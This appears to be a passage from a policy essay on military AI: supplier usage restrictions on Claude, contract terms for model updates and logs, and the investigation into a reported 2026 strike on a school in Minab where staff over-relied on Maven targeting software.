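Suppliers also have a good reason to refuse some uses, because they know how their models fail, just as an aircraft manufacturer knows the speed at which a wing may break. Amodei argued mainly on these grounds against using Claude in lethal autonomous warfare. The department's officials supported his argument when they complained that Claude was an unpredictable black box, as did Judge Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, when he said at the hearing that the model might not work as the government wanted. A model that may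 behave unpredictably when an analyst asks it a question should not choose, without supervision, whom to kill.

But reliability can justify a restriction only while the model is unreliable. A supplier that relies on this argument should specify which test results would lead it to lift the restriction, and should accept that the armed force knows more about classified operating conditions. The surveillance restriction depended less on reliability. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but he also argued that existing law had not been written for what AI makes possible. Legislators have a better claim than a company to correct the law, although a company may still decline to take part until they act.

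The designation may also discourage suppliers from reporting problems. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the ruling could allow similar action against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. Thirty-eight people working in AI told Judge Lin that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Weapons reviewers depend on suppliers to disclose a model's faults, and a company that fears exclusion may describe them less frankly. The appeals court found that the department objected to a contract term, not to Anthropic's speech. That only partly answers the concern, because a warning that a model is unfit for some use often leads to a contract term.

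### Contract terms for a changing model

The dispute was about which uses a contract may prohibit. An armed force also needs contract terms that help it control the model in the uses it has chosen. The terms below would prohibit no lawful use, so they are compatible with the January strategy.

The first control is advance notice of updates. Suppose a ranking tool helps a brigade find rocket launchers. The supplier should announce a new version at least 60 days before it replaces the old one, describe what changed in the data and training, and provide both versions so that testers can run them on the same images. The integrator should give the same notice before it changes the model's instructions, its data sources, or the score above which a vehicle appears on the commander's list. Lawyers can then decide whether the change requires a new legal review.

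The contract should also let the armed force keep the version it has tested until it approves another. This is fairly easy for a copy of Claude on a classified network, which doesn't change by itself. If the supplier runs the service, it has to promise to keep the old version available. Freezing a version also preserves its known faults, and suppliers will not support old models forever, so the contract needs an end date for that version. Security repairs to the surrounding software should continue throughout.

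The armed force should see the failures in test results as well as the average score. It needs the supplier's results for its kind of task, the integrator's results for the complete product, and the right to run its own secret tests. It should also own the logs. A useful log would record the model's version, the instructions and data it received, its answer, any refusal, and what the user did next. The supplier may be unable to see any of these records on a classified network, so the contract has to specify what the armed force will send the supplier when it wants a fault corrected. If the integrator stores the logs, it should have to hand them over even after the contract ends.

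Finally, the force needs a fallback in case the supplier withdraws, goes bankrupt or loses the government's approval. The Pentagon's 180 days to remove Claude could be too short. If a replacement for the ranking tool needs 3,000 trials and the testers can run 25 a day, testing alone takes 120 days, which leaves 60 for choosing the model, connecting it and training the staff. If a second tool has to wait for the same testers, its trials will end on day 240. A force could avoid this by testing a second model before it needs one, and by requiring the supplier to continue the service until the change is finished.

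These terms have to appear in every contract in the chain between the armed force and the company that trains the model. Anthropic's usage policy reached the Pentagon through partner companies, and a right to notice is of little use to the targeting cell if only the integrator has it. The force should also check that its backup isn't the same model inside another company's product. Some systems may have no adequate replacement, so the cell should regularly practise finding and checking targets without the model, at whatever slower rate its people can manage.

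## Investigation and responsibility after harm

When a strike may have killed the wrong people, investigators have to find out whether the fault lay in a model, its data, an order or someone's decision, because each needs a different correction. Australia assigns this work to after-action evaluation, the last of its nine stages. An American strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, shows how difficult such an investigation can be when AI has helped prepare the targets.

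### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Shalev's newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that UN investigators counted 157 dead and the town's prosecutor 156. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats Iranian Press TV's total of 168. The UN and Press TV both count 123 children, so their totals differ only in the number of adults. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that there has been no final accounting.

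Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reported within a week of the strike that American investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible. Later in March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside US Central Command, which had conducted the strike (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). Officials have since told reporters that the investigation has been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the congressional elections at the earliest. The report was still not public in early December, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what is known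 about the findings therefore comes from unnamed officials who could share only part of them.

### What old data and AI contributed

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 it had been walled off from the base and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database that targeting staff use. That database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

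According to the officials, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since software can work as intended while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform.

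On this evidence, the original error came from people who had left a wrong label in a database, not from the AI. Staff working without Maven might have chosen the same site. But Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and during those hours somebody might have looked at a recent image. More than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours, and the officials also blame how quickly staff had to finish the list.

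The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had acted on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This may be compatible with the officials' account, because a report of a commander's presence could have raised the priority of a site already labeled as military. The remedies would differ, though, because a check for old labels would not catch a false report from the same week.

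The other account comes from Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), an Iranian state outlet's version of a CNN report. It claims that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that their intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. If so, adding more warnings to Maven would be a weak remedy, because commanders overrode the automated warnings they already had.

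### From preserving records to correcting orders

The UN human rights office said after the strike that the forces responsible for an attack have the duty to investigate it. A proper investigation would have six steps:

1. **Preserve the records.** Someone outside the unit copies the logs, images, messages and software before a routine deletion or update destroys them.
2. **Reconstruct the decision.** Investigators establish what each person and each program contributed, and in what order.
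3. **Assess the law.** Lawyers apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions to the information people had or could reasonably have obtained at the time.
4. **Assign responsibility.** Investigators identify who failed in which duty and refer possible crimes to prosecutors.
5. **Compensate where appropriate.** The state pays reparations if it broke the law. It may also make voluntary payments when it did not.
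6. **Correct the cause.** The people in charge of the data, software, training and orders each receive the findings that concern them and have to respond.

The second step is the hardest when AI is involved, but investigators can separate each factor's contribution by changing one thing at a time. For Minab, they would load the version of Maven that staff used in February, give it the same data and confirm that it again recommended the school. If the recommendation disappeared when they corrected the label and ran it again, the wrong label was necessary for the mistake. Next, they could give the uncorrected data to experienced staff without Maven, hiding the school among 50 other sites. If those staff also nominated the school, the mistake did not depend on the software, although the software's speed might still have removed a chance to catch it.

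These tests require good logs. The table lists what a useful log would contain and what each part could help establish.

| Record | Question for investigators at Minab |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model and software, with settings and instructions | Can they reproduce the recommendation? |
| Inputs, with the source and date of each | Was the military label older than the school's walls? |
| Recommendation and rank | Did the software or the staff put the site on the first day's list? |
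| Confidence score, what it measured, and any warnings | Could staff see that the data was old? |
| Human edits, overrides and refusals, with names and reasons | Did someone dismiss a warning, and why? |
| Times of display, approval, launch and impact | How long did each reviewer have? |
| Orders, legal advice and estimates of civilian harm | Which checks did the rules require? |

The times could also show how far apart the missiles struck. A caption published by Fox News refers to two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart, but a munitions expert who examined images and videos for Stewart and Ali thought the school and the compound were hit simultaneously or nearly so. If the strikes were 40 minutes apart, investigators should ask whether anyone saw the effects of the first missile and could have stopped the second.

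Even a complete log may show only that an officer kept a page open for 40 seconds, not whether the officer read it. A log confined to Maven would not have included the analyst's note from 2019, so investigators have to search systems that the targeting staff never opened. If a contractor stores the logs, the armed force needs a contractual right to obtain them.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a book chapter from an American defence institute, Filler warns against confusing traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, with accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. Filler points out that AI can improve traceability because it can record the information considered and the options rejected, which a tired officer may forget. But somebody still has to use that record to hold people to account.

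### Four kinds of responsibility

A mistaken strike can break the law without anyone being guilty of a crime. The main kinds of responsibility differ in what investigators have to prove.

| Kind | Conduct | Knowledge | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state's forces break an international obligation | No guilty individual is necessary, though some rules depend on what people knew | An end to the violation, and reparations |
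| Individual criminal liability | A person commits, orders or assists a war crime | Usually intent or knowledge; some courts accept recklessness | Conviction |
| Command responsibility | A commander with effective control fails to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes | The commander knew, or should have known, of the crimes | Conviction |
| Administrative discipline | A person breaks an order or neglects a duty | Carelessness may be enough | Reprimand or loss of command |

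The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on Minab was a war crime, an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the deaths were not a side effect of an attack on the neighbouring base. It found no evidence of military use of the school. It considered the United States' failure to verify the target worse than negligence, because the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission's report is not legally binding, but prosecutors could use its evidence. The White House dismissed the report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

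The mission's reasoning is stronger for state responsibility than for criminal liability. By 2019, the American government had information in its files that should have cast doubt on the target, but that information was spread among people and systems. The analyst who saw the changes may have had no part in the strike, and the officer who approved it may never have seen the analyst's note. A state can be responsible for failing to connect the analyst's information to the strike decision. A prosecutor, however, has to prove that a particular person was aware of the risk and went ahead, and cannot establish that awareness by combining what several people knew.

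The reported database warnings therefore matter a great deal, because if a commander read a warning about this site and dismissed it without checking, that might be evidence of recklessness. Recklessness may not be enough in every court. Judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for unlawful attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

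Command responsibility might not make the commander liable, because it depends on a crime by a subordinate. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, there was no crime to prevent or punish. The same problem would arise if a loitering munition attacked a school bus by itself, because the munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to examine the commander's own decision to launch it. Discipline has a lower threshold, since a military service can remove an officer for carelessly failing to check a date.

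The families could receive reparations without any of these convictions, but only if a state were willing to pay or a court could order payment. Iran says it has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries and may take the case to the International Criminal Court. The lawsuits face serious obstacles because states generally have immunity in foreign courts for the wartime acts of their armed forces, and American law excludes most claims arising from combat abroad. Voluntary payment by the United States would be simpler, but it is not available as long as Washington does not accept responsibility. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the United States and Israel to assess their responsibility, publish the findings and account fully for the harm to civilians.

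### The argument that nobody can be responsible

In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by sufficiently autonomous weapons. He ruled out the programmers because they may have warned users that the weapon could make mistakes, and because they cannot control what it does once it learns and makes its own choices. He ruled out the commanding officer, who did not choose the target and could not predict that the weapon would choose it. He also ruled out the machine, which cannot be meaningfully punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each wrongful killing, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

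Filler replies that any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent in the technology. Filler argues that a commander who authorises a weapon to attack certain targets within set limits delegates the attack's execution but remains responsible for it. Commanders should not use a weapon whose behaviour cannot be reliably understood in the circumstances, and are to blame if they do. Filler compares this with the captain of an American warship, who answers for a collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. Filler is less worried about machines acting alone than about leaders who use confidence scores and procedures as a "moral car wash", which makes a killing feel technically authorised instead of their own decision.

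This answers Sparrow's point about unpredictability well. An officer who launches a munition without knowing how it behaves near farms has made a blameworthy choice before the munition selects a target. But the naval comparison proves less than Filler needs. The navy may relieve the captain of command because her ship was badly run, but it would need much more to convict her of killing the people on the other vessel. Command in the naval sense justifies administrative discipline, but Sparrow asked who deserves blame for a wrongful death.

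Some of Sparrow's responsibility gap remains when everyone has done their job and the munition still hits a farm truck because of an error nobody could have anticipated. Requiring the commander to explain the decision and the state to compensate the family is reasonable, but imprisoning anyone might be unjust. Conventional weapons can leave the same gap, for example when a shell with an undetectable defect falls on a house.

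The Minab strike supports Filler's claim about institutions, but only for weapons that don't choose their own targets. People chose to send the Tomahawks to that building, and nine months later nobody had publicly answered for it. An armed force can therefore leave responsibility unassigned even when no autonomous weapon is involved, but the case does not show that better institutions would resolve Sparrow's problem for autonomous weapons.

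### Whether Accountable Officers would close the gap

Australia tries to settle in advance who is accountable for an AI capability, using Accountable Officers and documented handovers between them. The Australian Department of Defence gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples of such officers. After a handover, the first officer remains accountable for earlier decisions. An officer may delegate authority down the chain of command, in writing, but remains accountable. Each handover must include an explanation of how people are supposed to control the system, and the Accountable Officer must ensure that users are suitably trained.

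These rules address one of the problems at Minab fairly well. Suppose Australia bought a tool like Maven. The officer in charge of acquisition would have to record its limitations, which should include the fact that it does not check whether a site's use has changed. The next officer would receive that record and train the targeting staff accordingly. If the staff still expected the tool to catch outdated data, investigators could see whether the first officer had omitted the limitation, the second had failed to pass it on, or the staff had ignored it.

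The rules would help less with a wrong label in an intelligence database. An ordinary database might not count as an AI capability, so it might have no Accountable Officer, even though its contents determine what the AI recommends. The department could close this gap by also naming an official for every database that feeds a targeting tool and requiring them to record when someone last checked each entry.

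Responsibility for a tool is also different from responsibility for an attack. A capability manager in Canberra may know the software's error rate but have no authority over the target list, which a commander controls. The policy makes all officials accountable for their own contributions, so the commander is still accountable. But it gives no method for dividing responsibility between them when a bad recommendation and a hurried approval combine.

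The policy also does not specify whether being accountable means explaining and correcting a failure or losing one's post. If a careful officer lost their career over an unforeseeable error, the policy would have moved the moral crumple zone to a higher rank. A sensible rule would require the Accountable Officer to explain every serious error, but would allow punishment only for officers who had neglected a duty. This would close the part of the gap that comes from not knowing whom to ask. It could not make anyone guilty of a crime, and it would work only if the department investigated and someone outside the department could read the findings.

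### What remains of the Pentagon's civilian harm programme

After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm. These teams mapped where civilians lived and worked, assessed who might be present and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. Hegseth dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that cuts of roughly 90% had left fewer than 20 staff across several teams. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

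No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials blame both the cuts and a decision not to involve the group in planning. The reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. Staffing would have been a problem in any case, since one person could have reviewed only a small share of the first day's targets as the war approached.

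Some of the programme survives in writing, in the civilian harm material of the April 2026 targeting doctrine. According to NDTV, the Pentagon approved the doctrine only weeks after announcing the Minab investigation, so it cannot reflect the completed findings. Central Command also held a symposium on civilian harm in October with technical experts and some allies. Neither the doctrine nor the symposium replaces the people who used to examine target lists.

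Palantir, the supplier, seems to have learned at least one lesson from the strike. A person familiar with the matter said the company has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it has already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot judge how useful the function is without knowing how many errors it misses. It would also do little good if commanders could dismiss its warnings as easily as they reportedly dismissed the earlier ones.

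It is harder for findings to reach the people who write orders and decide staffing. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the formal investigation. An investigating general can tell Cooper's staff to recheck old labels, but has little power over the cuts Hegseth made or the administration's demand for an overwhelming first day. Other inquiries have moved slowly. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report of delays to a separate intelligence review, which would be a natural way to tell the people who maintain target databases what went wrong. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) reports that by July the department had not begun the final phase of a full investigation.

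The terms of an inquiry can also limit what it corrects. The day after Minab, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. An official explained in WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* that the Army's investigation set out to establish facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. The investigation recommended no discipline. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages. The report offers little advice on preventing another such attack, although some soldiers had given sworn statements about shortcomings in the port's security. A similarly narrow inquiry into Minab could establish which missile hit the school without leading to any changes in the targeting database.

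Congress may force some disclosure. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks the release of other investigations into civilian harm. The Pentagon can delay the House deadline by describing the investigation as ongoing. A deadline that ran from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid.

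The officials who write targeting orders could, without waiting for publication, forbid planned strikes on any fixed site unless an analyst had compared its label with an image from the previous 90 days and signed the result. The rule would slow an opening attack on 1,000 targets, and some strikes might have to wait. At Minab, it would have required an analyst to check a recent image of the building, which had been visibly separate from the base for almost a decade.
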